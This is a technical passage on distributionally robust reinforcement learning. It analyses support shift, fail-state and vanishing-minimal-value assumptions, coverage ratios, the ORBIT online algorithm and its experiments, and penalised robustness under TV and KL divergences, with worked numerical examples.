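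Gu and colleagues' theorem bounds the average gap by order $d^2H^2/(\alpha\sqrt K)$. Their introduction gives the rate as $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$, but $\alpha$ is at most $1/d$, so the theorem's bound is at least of order $d^3H^2/\sqrt K$. The sum over coordinates helps explain why they need an exploration assumption. Online algorithms for ordinary linear problems can rely on $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ shrinking as they revisit the same features. But the sum stays above 0.70 for as long as an algorithm drops only half-soft toys.

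## States that never appear in the data

In the three-step example, the agent reaches state B with probability 0.001 under the nominal model, so it takes about 20,000 episodes to collect enough records to find the right action there. If the probability were 0.0001, it would take about 200,000 episodes. The loss from the wrong action would hardly change, because the agent would still reach B about one time in five under the worst model.

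If the nominal probability of moving to B is zero, every recorded episode goes from the start to G and on to success. The TV ball of radius 0.2 still contains a first transition that leads to B with probability 0.2, so the action chosen at B affects the robust value.

The two actions at B are $x$ and $y$. In one model, $x$ succeeds with probability 0.9 and $y$ with probability 0.4. In a second model, the two rates are swapped. The models agree everywhere else, so they produce identical data. A learned policy that takes $x$ at B with probability $q$ loses $0.2\times0.5\times(1-q)$ in the first model and $0.2\times0.5\times q$ in the second. The average of these two losses is 0.05 for any $q$, no matter how many episodes the data contains.

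Missing data can also make the ordinary problem unsolvable, for example when the log lacks the best action, but a different behaviour policy would have recorded that action. Changing the behaviour policy doesn't help with B, because nothing the agent does in the nominal model leads there.

### The hardness example

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem the "curse of support shift". A distribution's support is the set of outcomes with positive probability, and a support shift occurs when a perturbed model can reach next states outside the nominal model's support.

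The example has two states, two actions and three steps. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. The agent starts in the good state, and under $P^0$ it never leaves. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$. Two versions of the problem differ only in which action has the higher probability. The radius $\rho$ is at most $q$.

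The robust values follow from three backups. At the last step, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0. At the second step, an action in the bad state that leads back to the good state with nominal probability $p$ is worth $p-\rho$, because the worst model reduces the chance of recovery by $\rho$. At the first step, the worst model moves the agent to the bad state with probability $\rho$. Choosing the wrong action in the bad state therefore lowers the robust value by $\rho(p-q)$, and any learner loses at least half of that on average over the two versions. With $p=0.9$, $q=0.4$ and $\rho=0.2$, the minimum average loss is again 0.05.

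Lu and colleagues prove the result for a learner that collects its own data in the nominal environment and may change its policy after every episode. Its suboptimality gaps over $K$ episodes still add up to at least order $\rho HK$, so the average gap per episode stays at least order $\rho H$ no matter how many episodes it runs. The factor $H$ comes from a longer version of the example. A learner with a fixed log has no more information, so the obstacle applies to it too.

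The difficulty remains when the probability is positive but very small. Lu and colleagues also consider a version in which the good state leads to the bad one with probability $2^{-H}$. Every state is then in the nominal support, but for $H=40$ the probability is about one in a trillion. A theorem that assumes only positive probabilities can therefore apply to a problem that nobody could solve in practice.

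### How bad the policy can be

Liu and Xu note that their coverage assumption, $\kappa>0$, rules out states that appear only in perturbed models. They conjecture that if such states exist, a policy learned from nominal data alone "could be arbitrarily bad". They also prove a lower bound on the suboptimality gap of any algorithm, but it does not establish the conjecture, because the problems constructed for its proof satisfy the assumption.

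The two-model argument confirms that more data need not help. How much a learner loses, however, depends on the radius and the number of steps. Let $\pi^0$ be the ordinary optimal policy for $P^0$, which a log can teach without any data on unseen states. Compare a run of $\pi^0$ in $P^0$ with a run in some other model of the set. At each step the two next-state distributions have at least $1-\rho$ of their probability in common. One can therefore pair the runs so that they are still together at step $h$ with probability at least $(1-\rho)^{h-1}$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average rewards at step $h$ differ by at most $1-(1-\rho)^{h-1}$. Adding up the steps gives

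$$V_1^{\pi^0,P^0}(\mu)-V_1^{\pi^0,\rho}(\mu)\le\sum_{h=1}^H\big[1-(1-\rho)^{h-1}\big]=H-\frac{1-(1-\rho)^H}{\rho}\le H\big(1-(1-\rho)^H\big).$$

Because $P^0$ belongs to the uncertainty set, no policy has a robust value above $V_1^{\pi^0,P^0}(\mu)$. The suboptimality gap of $\pi^0$ therefore satisfies the same bound.

| Radius, with $H=20$ | $H-\frac{1-(1-\rho)^H}{\rho}$ | $H(1-(1-\rho)^H)$ |
|---|---|---|
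| 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 15.1 | 19.8 |

With a radius of 0.001, unseen states can reduce such a learner's total reward by at most about 1% of the maximum of 20, so it is wrong to call the result "arbitrarily bad". With a radius of 0.2, the bound allows a loss of three quarters of the maximum.

Losses of that order do occur. Suppose every recorded state gives reward 1 per step whatever the agent does. In one unseen state, which the agent can never leave, one action gives reward 1 and the other 0, and the learner cannot tell from the data which action is rewarded. The optimal robust policy has return $H$ in every model. A perturbed model can lead to the unseen state with probability $\rho$ at each step, and the learner can only guess there. Averaged over the two possibilities for the rewarded action, the learner loses at least half of the tighter bound, or 7.5 when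 $H=20$ and $\rho=0.2$. The conjecture is therefore close to the truth for long tasks with a large radius.

A learner can achieve the bound by ignoring robustness, but a robust algorithm may do worse. If it misestimates the values of unseen states, it may also choose bad actions in states that the data covers well.

### Rare and unseen states under TV and KL

A KL ball adds no new next states, so it avoids support shift, but it can make a very unlikely next state much more likely. In the table, a TV ball of radius 0.2 and a KL ball of radius 0.882 have nearly the same effect on a state with nominal probability 0.001.

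| Nominal probability of B | Largest in the TV ball | Largest in the KL ball | Episodes for ten records of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.201 | 0.200 | 20 thousand |
| 0.000001 | 0.200 | 0.085 | 20 million |
| 0.000000001 | 0.200 | 0.052 | 20 billion |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | No number is enough |

When B's nominal probability is one in a million, the KL ball allows it to become 85,000 times as likely, and taking the wrong action in B lowers the robust value by about 0.04. As the nominal probability $p$ shrinks, the largest probability the ball allows for B falls only about as fast as $1/\log(1/p)$, so even a nominal probability of $10^{-100}$ can become about 0.004. B stops affecting the robust value only when its nominal probability is exactly zero.

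KL sets also make estimation harder. If B has a nominal probability of one in a million, about 90% of logs with 100,000 episodes contain no visit to it. The estimated first transition then leads to G with certainty, and a KL ball around that estimate contains no other distribution. For a policy that takes the wrong action at B, an algorithm without a penalty would estimate a robust value of 1, although the true value is about 0.95. Shi and Chi's theorem for KL sets avoids such logs by requiring a minimum number of episodes that grows as the smallest positive probabilities shrink.

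*DR-SAC* (2025), a robust version of a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, puts a KL ball around each nominal next-state distribution. If a gripper never breaks in the simulator, it never breaks in any model in the ball. A KL ball is therefore suitable when the designer is worried about errors in the frequencies of known events, while a TV ball also allows for events that the simulator leaves out.

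Whether a "TV" set allows support shift depends on how TV is defined. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2024) introduces TV as an $f$-divergence, which averages a function $f$ of the ratio $p(s')/q(s')$ under $q$, with $f(t)=|t-1|/2$ for TV. The ratio is undefined where $q(s')=0$, and Lu and colleagues point out that earlier work on TV sets implicitly excluded such next states. With that restriction, a TV ball around a deterministic transition contains only that transition, so support shift cannot happen. Defining TV as half the sum of absolute differences imposes no such restriction.

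The two versions differ only in the term $\min_{s'}V(s')$ of the dual formula for TV balls. The full version takes the minimum over all states, and the restricted version takes it only over next states with positive nominal probability. In the example with B unseen, the full ball gives $1-0.2\times(1-0.9)=0.98$ for the best policy, and the restricted one gives 1.

The formula's other unknown is an average of capped values over nominal next states, which the learner can estimate from data logged under $P^0$. Unseen next states affect the backup only through $\min_{s'}V(s')$, so if the learner knew that minimum in advance, it would need no data from outside the nominal support for this backup.

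### Fail states

A fail state provides such a minimum. It gives zero reward, and under $P^0$ the agent either stays there or moves only to other states with zero reward. A perturbed model might let the agent leave, but the uncertainty set also contains $P^0$, under which the agent collects nothing. Since rewards are never negative, the robust value of a fail state is zero for every policy at every step.

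*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022), by Panaganti and co-authors, introduced the condition. According to Lu and colleagues, it was meant to make robust backups easier to compute with function approximation. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024), another paper by Liu and Xu, applies the condition to $d$-rectangular linear models, where it removes the need to search all next states for the lowest value.

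*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) proves that a fail state can also remove the need to consider next states outside the nominal support. For a fixed step, state and action, let $P^0$ be the nominal next-state distribution. Suppose the fail state $s_F$ has positive probability under $P^0$, with $V(s_F)=\min_{s'}V(s')=0$. For any distribution $q$ in the TV ball, let $m$ be the total probability that $q$ gives to states outside the nominal support, and let $\tilde q$ be the distribution obtained by moving all of $m$ to $s_F$ and leaving the rest of $q$ unchanged.

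The average value cannot rise, because the moved probability is now worth zero and was worth at least zero before. The distance to $P^0$ cannot rise either. Before the move, the outside states contributed $m$ to the sum of absolute differences. Afterwards they contribute nothing, and the term for the fail state satisfies

$$|q(s_F)+m-P^0(s_F)|\le|q(s_F)-P^0(s_F)|+m.$$

So $\tilde q$ is also in the ball and is at least as bad for the agent. Applying the construction to a worst-case distribution therefore gives another worst-case distribution that lies within the nominal support.

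Suppose the start state leads to G with probability 0.999 and to a fail state with probability 0.001, while B remains unseen. A distribution with 0.8 on G and 0.2 on B has TV distance 0.2 and gives the best policy a value of $0.8+0.2\times0.9=0.98$. Moving the 0.2 from B to the fail state lowers the value to 0.8 and the distance to 0.199, so the action at B no longer affects the worst case.

The proof requires the fail state $s_F$ to be in the nominal support because Zhou and Wei want the whole worst-case distribution to stay within that support. A weaker condition is enough for learning. If the nominal model never leads from the current state to $s_F$, the worst-case distribution may still move probability to it. This support shift is harmless because the value of $s_F$ is known.

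### Vanishing minimal value

Lu and colleagues make a more general assumption, which they call "vanishing minimal value", that the optimal robust policy has a robust value of zero in at least one state. Every policy then has a robust value of zero in that state, because no policy can do better than the optimal one or earn less than zero.

A fail state satisfies the assumption, but the assumption can also hold without one. Lu and colleagues give an example with two steps and two states. The reward is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and the nominal probability of moving from the first to the second is exactly $\rho$. The agent can therefore leave the first state under $P^0$, but not under the worst-case model. The same would be true in their hardness example if neither action led back to the good state with probability above $\rho$. The bad state would then have a worst-case value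 of zero, and the choice of action there would not matter.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) describes the assumption as normalising the lowest robust value to zero, which makes it sound weaker than it is. In the hardness example, one could subtract a constant so that the best action in the bad state is worth zero, but the other action would then have a negative value and the learner would still not know which action was better. The assumption is useful because zero is both the optimal value in some state and the lowest value any policy could have.

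With a minimum of zero, Lu and colleagues prove that

$$\inf_{\mathrm{TV}(p,P^0_{h,s,a})\le\rho}pV=(1-\rho)\inf_{p\,\le\,P^0_{h,s,a}/(1-\rho)}pV,$$

where the second infimum is over distributions that make no next state more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times as likely as under $P^0$. In the earlier example of a toy dropped above a bin, the next-state values are 4, 2 and 0, with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. For $\rho=0.2$, the ratio limit is 1.25, and the worst permitted probabilities are 0.625, 0.1875 and 0.1875. The average is 2.875, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 2.3, the same as the TV backup.

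Under one interpretation of the formula, the agent is lost with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the next state comes from a distribution close to the nominal one. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) gives a version for $d$-rectangular sets, but with the radius where $1-\rho$ should be. As printed, that version would make every backup zero at radius zero, where the robust backup should equal the ordinary one.

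### What this does to the coverage requirement

A next state can become at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times as likely, but its contribution is then multiplied by $1-\rho$, so its weight in the backup never exceeds its nominal probability. This bound is useful for offline learning with full TV balls and a known fail state.

The robust error recursion uses a distribution $\tilde P_{h,s,a^\star}$ that is worst for the estimated values $\hat V_{h+1}$. Pessimism keeps $\hat V_{h+1}$ between zero and the optimal robust value, so it is zero at the fail state. One worst distribution therefore removes up to $\rho$ of probability from the next states with the highest estimates and moves it to the fail state. All other next states keep at most their nominal probability. At the fail state, the difference $V_{h+1}^{\star,\rho}-\hat V_{h+1}$ is zero, and elsewhere it is never negative. The recursion becomes

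$$V_h^{\star,\rho}(s)-\hat V_h(s)\le P^0_{h,s,a^\star}\big(V_{h+1}^{\star,\rho}-\hat V_{h+1}\big)+2b_h(s,a^\star).$$

Repeating it for every step gives

$$V_1^{\star,\rho}(\mu)-V_1^{\hat\pi,\rho}(\mu)\le2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^\star,P^0}}\big[b_h(s,a)\big].$$

The coverage condition no longer takes a supremum over models, so the data only has to cover the optimal robust policy in the nominal model $P^0$, as in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. If that policy never reaches a state under $P^0$, having no data on that state does not increase the bound.

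A large $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$ does not by itself make a robust problem hard. In the original running example, B has probability 0.001 and the first transition can lead only to G or B. Suppose the TV ball also allows that transition to lead straight to failure, which is worth zero. The worst model then moves 0.2 of probability from G to failure and leaves B at 0.001. Taking the wrong action at B lowers the value by 0.0005, as in the ordinary problem. But $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$ is still at least 400, because its definition includes models that move the 0.2 to B, although they are no longer the worst.

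This also helps explain why Panaganti and colleagues could assume coverage only of occupancies in $P^0$. Their condition still applies to every candidate policy, whereas the recursion above involves only $\pi^\star$.

The argument does not apply to KL balls. The worst distribution in a KL ball raises the probabilities of all low-value next states together, so a fail state does not stop it from raising the probability of a rare state such as B.

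### When a fail state is a reasonable assumption

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* calls the fail-state requirement "mild" and gives the example of a robot, simulated or real, that falls and cannot recover. Zheng and Lin argue that the assumption fits many tasks that can end at any step. Their examples are soldiers at risk of death, hospital patients who may not survive the day, and players who can lose in any round of a computer game.

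The robot example depends on the assumption that a fallen robot cannot recover. If the robot can stand up again, a fallen position is another state like B, with a positive value that depends on what the robot does next, and a simulator in which the robot never falls provides no data on how to stand up. Similarly, a knocked-over bin is a fail state if it ends the task, but not if the arm can set it upright. Declaring it a fail state anyway would remove the difficulty from the theory by ignoring the recovery that a robust policy might need to learn.

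The assumption also changes what robustness means. With a full TV ball, the worst-case model can move probability $\rho$ to the fail state at every step, from every state. With $\rho=0.2$ and 20 steps, the agent may reach the last step with probability only $0.8^{19}$, about 1.4%. Robust policies for such a set therefore mostly protect against sudden failure and favour early rewards. This may make sense for a machine that can break at any moment, but less so for a hospital whose main worry is that patients respond to a drug somewhat differently from those in the records.

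Lu and colleagues apply their assumption to inventory control, where a shop orders stock without knowing future demand. Their model includes an absorbing "emergency" state that counts as a fail state. A real shop could probably recover from an emergency, so the absorbing state is a modelling choice. Their TV ball around the transitions is also conservative, since it allows for more than the changes in demand they start from.

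Adding a fail state to a problem does not generally repair it. For $\rho=0$ the addition is harmless, as both Lu and colleagues and Zheng and Lin note, because the nominal model never leads to the new state. For $\rho>0$ the TV ball contains models that reach it. In the example where B has nominal probability zero, the right action at B gives a robust value of 0.98 and the wrong one 0.88 before the addition. Afterwards both give 0.8, so every policy is optimal and the suboptimality gap is always zero. If the real environment leads to B one time in five, the wrong action still lowers the expected return by 0.1. The guarantee of 0.8 is true, but it no longer helps to choose between the actions.

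### Whether features can reach an unseen state

Without a fail state, a learner needs some other source of information about unseen states, and a linear model may supply it. Suppose the simulator contains only soft and hard toys, and a perturbed model also produces half-soft ones. With the earlier log of 99 soft and 24 hard drops, a half-soft toy's sum over coordinates in the DRPVI bound is

$$½\times\frac1{\sqrt{100}}+½\times\frac1{\sqrt{25}}=0.15,$$

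and it shrinks as the log gains more soft and hard drops. The algorithm can learn how to handle a half-soft toy without a single record of one.

If a glass toy has its own third factor, every recorded feature vector has a zero in its third entry. The third diagonal entry of $\Lambda_h$ therefore stays at 1, its value from the identity matrix, and the sum over coordinates for a glass toy is 1 however long the log gets.

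Liu and Xu's remark about their own assumption is too strict. The condition $\kappa>0$ excludes feature directions missing from the data, but it allows new states whose features are linear combinations of recorded ones. Their theorem covers these states as long as the linear model holds there. The conjecture about arbitrarily bad policies therefore concerns states whose features are not such combinations.

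The linear model removes the ambiguity by excluding one of the two models that fit the log. Suppose that in other, recorded states, an action with features $(1,0)$ succeeds with probability 0.9 and one with features $(0,1)$ succeeds with probability 0.4. If $x$ and $y$ respectively have these features at B, linearity implies that $x$ is the better action. The swapped model is excluded because it gives $x$ a success probability of 0.4 despite its features $(1,0)$, so it is not linear in the given features.

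Extending the estimates to unseen states therefore requires assuming that the features are known there and that the same factor distributions apply. The condition $\kappa>0$ only ensures that those distributions can be identified from the log. Data from the nominal model cannot test these assumptions at a state that the model never reaches. If half-soft toys split open on landing, the records of soft and hard toys will fit the linear model just as well, but the small penalty of 0.15 will be unjustified.

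Linearity alone is not enough either, because any finite decision process is linear if every state-action pair has its own coordinate, and every unseen state then adds new directions. Zheng and Lin prove a lower bound of order $\rho HK$ for two-player games in the linear framework, the same order as in the hardness example of Lu and colleagues.

Someone must also give DRPVI a list of possible states and their features, including states that never occur in the log, because its backup subtracts a term that depends on the lowest estimated value over all next states. A designer who has thought of half-soft toys can add them to the list. If there is a known fail state, the minimum is zero and the backup doesn't need the list.

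## Collecting the missing data and changing the robustness goal

When a log has few records of the states that matter in the worst case, a practitioner can collect more data or choose a robustness goal that depends less on those states. The new data can come from a simulator that starts in chosen states or from more episodes in the nominal environment.

### Starting a simulator where data are missing

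In the three-step example, collecting ten records of each action at B takes about 20,000 ordinary episodes. If $P^0$ is a simulator that can start at B, 20 short runs are enough. Starting at B also works when the nominal probability of reaching B is zero, because the missing data are records of what happens after B.

Simulator data spread evenly over all state-action pairs keep Shi and Chi's coefficient at or below the number of actions $A$ and also reduce the minimum sample size in their theorem. In the running example, this minimum drops from nearly three million episodes to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, because the smallest positive occupancy is now 1/10. With such data, their sample size grows linearly with the number of states, while the sample sizes in the earlier guarantees they compare it with grow at least quadratically.

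However, the factor $1/P^\star_{\min}$ remains, because a KL backup at the start depends on how often the start leads to B, and runs that begin at B don't show that. Someone must also know that B is worth querying, and the simulator must be accurate there. If its designers never expected the bin to fall over, it may model a fallen bin badly. With a log of hospital patients, there is usually nothing to query.

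### Exploring the nominal environment

Sometimes an agent can run new episodes in the nominal environment but cannot choose where they start. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this online setting for finite state spaces. The agent picks a policy $\pi^k$ for each episode $k$, and its regret is the sum of the suboptimality gaps over $K$ episodes. The gaps are still differences in robust value, although every episode runs in $P^0$.

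Their measure of difficulty is the supremal visitation ratio. For a policy $\pi$, let $P^{w,\pi}$ be the model in the uncertainty set that is worst for $\pi$, and let $d_h^{\pi,P}(s)$ be the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ in model $P$. Then

$$C_{\text{vr}}=\sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{d_h^{\pi,P^{w,\pi}}(s)}{d_h^{\pi,P^0}(s)}.$$

This ratio equals 1 when $\rho=0$. In the running example it is 201, compared with an unclipped robust ratio of 402 for the log. The behaviour policy's factor of 2 is missing because the same policy appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Exploration can therefore remove the mismatch between policies but not the mismatch between models. No action in the example makes B more likely, so an exploring agent still needs about 1,000 episodes for each visit to B.

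$C^\star_{\text{rob}}$ involves one policy and every model, whereas $C_{\text{vr}}$ involves every policy but only the worst model for each. The reason lies in the algorithm, Online Robust Bellman Iteration (ORBIT). Before each episode it works backwards through the steps and computes

$$\hat Q_h^k(s,a)=\min\Big\{r_h(s,a)+\inf_{p\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(\hat P^{0,k}_{h,s,a})}p\hat V_{h+1}^k+b_h^k(s,a),\ H-h+1\Big\},$$

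where $\hat P^{0,k}$ is the current estimate of $P^0$. It then follows the policy that maximises $\hat Q_h^k$ for one episode and updates the counts. DRVI-LCB subtracts $b_h$, but ORBIT adds it, so that actions with few records look attractive. For TV sets the bonus is

$$b_h^k(s,a)=2HS\sqrt{\frac{2\log(12SAH^2K^2/\delta)}{\max\{n_h(s,a),1\}}}+\frac1K,$$

where $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of visits so far.

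With high probability $\hat V^k$ is never below the optimal robust value, so the gap of $\pi^k$ is at most $\hat V_1^k-V_1^{\pi^k,\rho}$. If $a$ is the action of $\pi^k$ in state $s$, the recursion is

$$\hat V_h^k(s)-V_h^{\pi^k,\rho}(s)\le P^{w,\pi^k}_{h,s,a}\big(\hat V_{h+1}^k-V_{h+1}^{\pi^k,\rho}\big)+2b_h^k(s,a).$$

In the offline recursion, the subtracted infimum contained the estimated values, so the relevant model depended on the log. Here the infimum contains the true robust values of $\pi^k$, so the relevant model is the true worst-case model for that policy. The supremum over $\pi$ appears because $\pi^k$ could be any policy.

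The regret is therefore at most twice the sum of the bonuses that each $\pi^k$ would accumulate in its worst model. The visit counts grow at the rate of visits in the nominal model, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the ratio of worst-model to nominal visit rates into a factor $\sqrt{C_{\text{vr}}}$. The table gives the main terms of He and colleagues' upper bounds, up to logarithmic factors. The $\chi^2$ divergence in the last row is the average of $(p(s')/q(s')-1)^2$ under $q$, and $P_{\min}$ is a known lower bound on all positive nominal transition probabilities.

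| Uncertainty set | Regret after $K$ episodes |
|---|---|
| TV | $H^2\sqrt{C_{\text{vr}}S^3AK}$ |
| KL | $\big(1+\frac{H\sqrt S}{\rho P_{\min}}\big)H\sqrt{C_{\text{vr}}SAK}$ |
| $\chi^2$ | $(1+\sqrt\rho)\,H^2\sqrt{C_{\text{vr}}S^3AK}$ |

For TV uncertainty sets, this means about $C_{\text{vr}}S^3AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, if one deploys a policy drawn at random from those the agent used. ORBIT does not take $C_{\text{vr}}$ as an input, although its KL bonus contains $P_{\min}$.

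He and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{C_{\text{vr}}K}$ on some problem, so the upper bound's dependence on $C_{\text{vr}}$ and $K$ is the best possible. For TV sets, the upper bound has an additional factor of $H^2\sqrt{S^3A}$, which is about 142 in the running example, so a large gap remains between the bounds in their dependence on $H$, $S$ and $A$.

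The construction showing that learning can be exponentially hard makes one critical state exponentially rare in $P^0$ but gives it a constant probability in the worst model. A wrong action there reduces robust value by a constant amount. With $C_{\text{vr}}=2^{2A}$, the lower bound becomes $2^A\sqrt K$. For ten actions, the ratio $C_{\text{vr}}$ is about a million. The construction ties the state's rarity to $A$ so that the ratio grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but adding actions does not by itself make a state rare. Since regret cannot exceed $HK$, the bound can only apply once $K$ is at least of order $2^{2A}/H^2$. Support shift is the case where the ratio is infinite.

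### Tests of ORBIT

The first ORBIT experiment varies coverage directly, unlike the experiments with DRVI-LCB and DRPVI. The task has three steps, six states and ten actions. Whatever the agent does, the start leads to a risky state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a safe one. The safe state leads to a reward of ½. In the risky state, one action earns 1 with probability 5/6, and the other nine earn 1 with probability ½. The TV radius is 1/3. The worst model raises the probability of the risky state to $p+1/3$ and lowers the two success rates to ½ and 1/6, which gives $C_{\text{vr}}=3+1/p$.

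He and colleagues ran ORBIT for 1,000 episodes, tested the learned policy 2,000 times in the worst model, and repeated this 50 times. The optimal policy earns ½ on average for every $p$. The learned policy fell further short of this as $p$ shrank and $C_{\text{vr}}$ grew. When $p=0.01$, the ratio is 103. About ten of the 1,000 episodes then reach the risky state, one for each action, and a wrong choice reduces the reward by 0.11 in the worst model.

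The set-up is inconsistent. In the stated worst model, the safe state never leads to zero reward, so this model belongs to a TV ball that allows no new next states. But ORBIT's TV backup uses the lowest value over all states, which corresponds to the full TV ball. The same action is best in the risky state under both balls, so the experiment still shows the effect of rare visits.

The second task has three steps, five states, and five actions numbered 0 to 4. At the start, action $a$ leads to an absorbing goal worth 1 per step with probability $0.5-a/10$, to an absorbing zero-reward state with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a state with small rewards. Higher-numbered actions earn slightly more immediate reward. The test environment diverts a fraction $q$ of the goal probability to the zero-reward state. After 1,000 training episodes, all the robust versions of ORBIT outperformed a non-robust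 version when $q$ exceeded 0.6.

That threshold follows from the transition probabilities. If the agent always takes action 4 after the first step, choosing action 0 at the start earns $0.112+(1-q)$ in total and choosing action 4 earns $0.424+0.2(1-q)$, which are equal at $q=0.61$. Without a shift, the cautious choice gives up almost half the reward, earning 0.62 instead of 1.11. The experiment therefore supports the robust objective, but it is not a hard test of exploration, since every state after the first step is easy to reach.

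Frozen Lake is harder to explore. An agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it and earns a reward of 1 only if it is at the goal on the last of 25 steps. During training, it moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips sideways. In the tests, the environment also reverses the chosen direction with a probability between 0 and 0.3. After 1,000 training episodes, the robust versions beat the non-robust one in most cases, with results averaged over 20 repetitions.

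In these two tasks, He and colleagues replaced the theorem's bonus with $c/\sqrt K$, and for Frozen Lake they tuned both $c$ and the radius. On the standard 16-square map, the theorem's bonus would still exceed the maximum value of 25 after 1,000 visits. If $K$ is the number of episodes, as elsewhere in the paper, the replacement is the same for every state and action and cannot direct the agent to rare ones. They may have meant $K$ to be the visit count. Either way, the Frozen Lake results provide little evidence about the theoretical exploration rule.

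### The same ratio with general function approximation

*Scaling Online Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extends online learning to large state spaces with TV uncertainty sets. It is the December 2025 version of *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*. Its "robust coverability coefficient" $C_{\text{rcov}}$ is the same quantity as $C_{\text{vr}}$, with the letters for the two occupancies swapped. The algorithm keeps every value function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one and follows the most optimistic of them.

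Apart from an approximation error, the regret is of order

$$C_{\text{rcov}}\,H^2\min\{H,1/\rho\}\sqrt{K\log(KH|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)},$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ are the sizes of the two function classes the algorithm searches. The number of states does not appear, but the coefficient is now outside the square root. The required number of episodes therefore grows with $C_{\text{rcov}}^2$, although the paper's introduction omits the square. For a finite state space, this bound is better than ORBIT's only if $C_{\text{rcov}}\min\{H,1/\rho\}^2$ is below $S^2$. With a ratio of 201, three steps and $\rho=0.2$, that takes at least 43 states.

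Ghosh and colleagues also assume fail states. Under their definition, the coefficient can still be infinite, although they write that fail states guarantee it is finite. Suppose the agent never leaves a good state under $P^0$, and a fail state is never reached from any other state under $P^0$. The worst model moves probability $\rho$ to the fail state, whose nominal occupancy is zero, so the ratio is infinite.

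The claim becomes true if the supremum leaves out fail states. He et al. prove that with fail states and a TV ball, the worst model makes no non-fail next state more likely than $P^0$ does. By induction over the steps, the occupancy of each non-fail state is then at most its nominal occupancy, so the ratio is at most 1. Leaving out the fail states should be harmless, because no action there can cause a loss.

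### A smaller radius or a penalty

A smaller radius reduces the amount of data needed. In the running example, the worst model reaches B with probability 0.201 when $\rho=0.2$ and 0.021 when $\rho=0.02$. With the smaller radius, keeping the expected gap below 0.001 takes three records of each action instead of ten, or about 6,000 episodes instead of 20,000. At $\rho=0.001$, the learner needs no records of B, since even a wrong choice creates a gap of only 0.001. However, a smaller radius also means the guarantee covers fewer environments, so reducing $\rho$ makes sense if 0.2 was overcautious, but not merely because the log is short.

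Another option is to allow any perturbation but charge for it. With a weight $\lambda>0$, the penalised value of a policy is

$$V_1^{\pi,\lambda}(\mu)=\inf_P\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H r_h(s_h,a_h)+\lambda D\big(P_{h,s_h,a_h},P^0_{h,s_h,a_h}\big)\Big].$$

A small $\lambda$ penalises perturbations only lightly, which makes the policy cautious, so $\lambda$ acts roughly like $1/\rho$. The guarantee also weakens gradually as divergence grows. In any model $P$, the policy earns at least its penalised value minus $\lambda$ times the expected total divergence along its path, whereas a hard set gives no guarantee for models just outside its boundary.

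How much the penalty reduces the need for data depends on the divergence. The table shows what happens in the running example when the policy takes the wrong action at B. The first transition can again lead only to G or B.

| Goal | Worst-case probability of B | Loss from the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| TV ball, $\rho=0.2$ | 0.201 | 0.10 |
| TV penalty, $\lambda=0.3$ | 1 | 0.30 |
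| KL penalty, $\lambda=0.3$ | 0.007 | 0.002 |

A TV penalty is the same for every unit of probability moved. Moving a unit from G to B lowers the mistaken policy's reward by 0.6 and adds a penalty of 0.3, so in the worst-case model all of G's probability moves to B. A TV penalty can therefore make rare states matter more than a ball does.

A KL penalty is milder. For next-step values $V$, the worst distribution is proportional to $P^0_{h,s,a}(s')e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$, so no next state, however rare, can become more than $e^{(\max V-\min V)/\lambda}$ times as likely. A KL ball has no such limit. The two values of $\lambda$ in the table are on different scales, but this difference between the divergences does not depend on the scale.

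The published coverage conditions do not use it. Tang and colleagues' condition for the penalised linear model still includes every model whose divergence is at most the largest optimal value divided by $\lambda$. Applied to the first transition in the example, with $\lambda=0.3$, this limit includes models in which B is about 580 times as likely as in $P^0$. The exponential formula allows a factor of at most 28 for any values between 0 and 1. With a TV penalty, the condition is also too strong when $\lambda$ is large. Once $\lambda$ exceeds the largest possible value, the penalty for any perturbation is greater than the reduction in value it causes, so the problem is the ordinary non-robust one, but the condition still includes perturbed models.

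Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound that contains the same supremum over models, but it applies to a family of problems they construct and does not show that every penalised problem needs this much coverage. Estimation also introduces $e^{H/\lambda}$ into their KL bound. For $H=20$ steps, this is about 2.7 when $\lambda=20$ and 22,000 when $\lambda=2$.

With a TV penalty, as with a TV ball, a known fail state removes the need for data covering the perturbed models. The backup is then the average of $\min\{V(s'),\lambda\}$ under the nominal model $P^0$. Capping the optimal and estimated values at $\lambda$ cannot widen the gap between them, so the error recursion uses only $P^0$.

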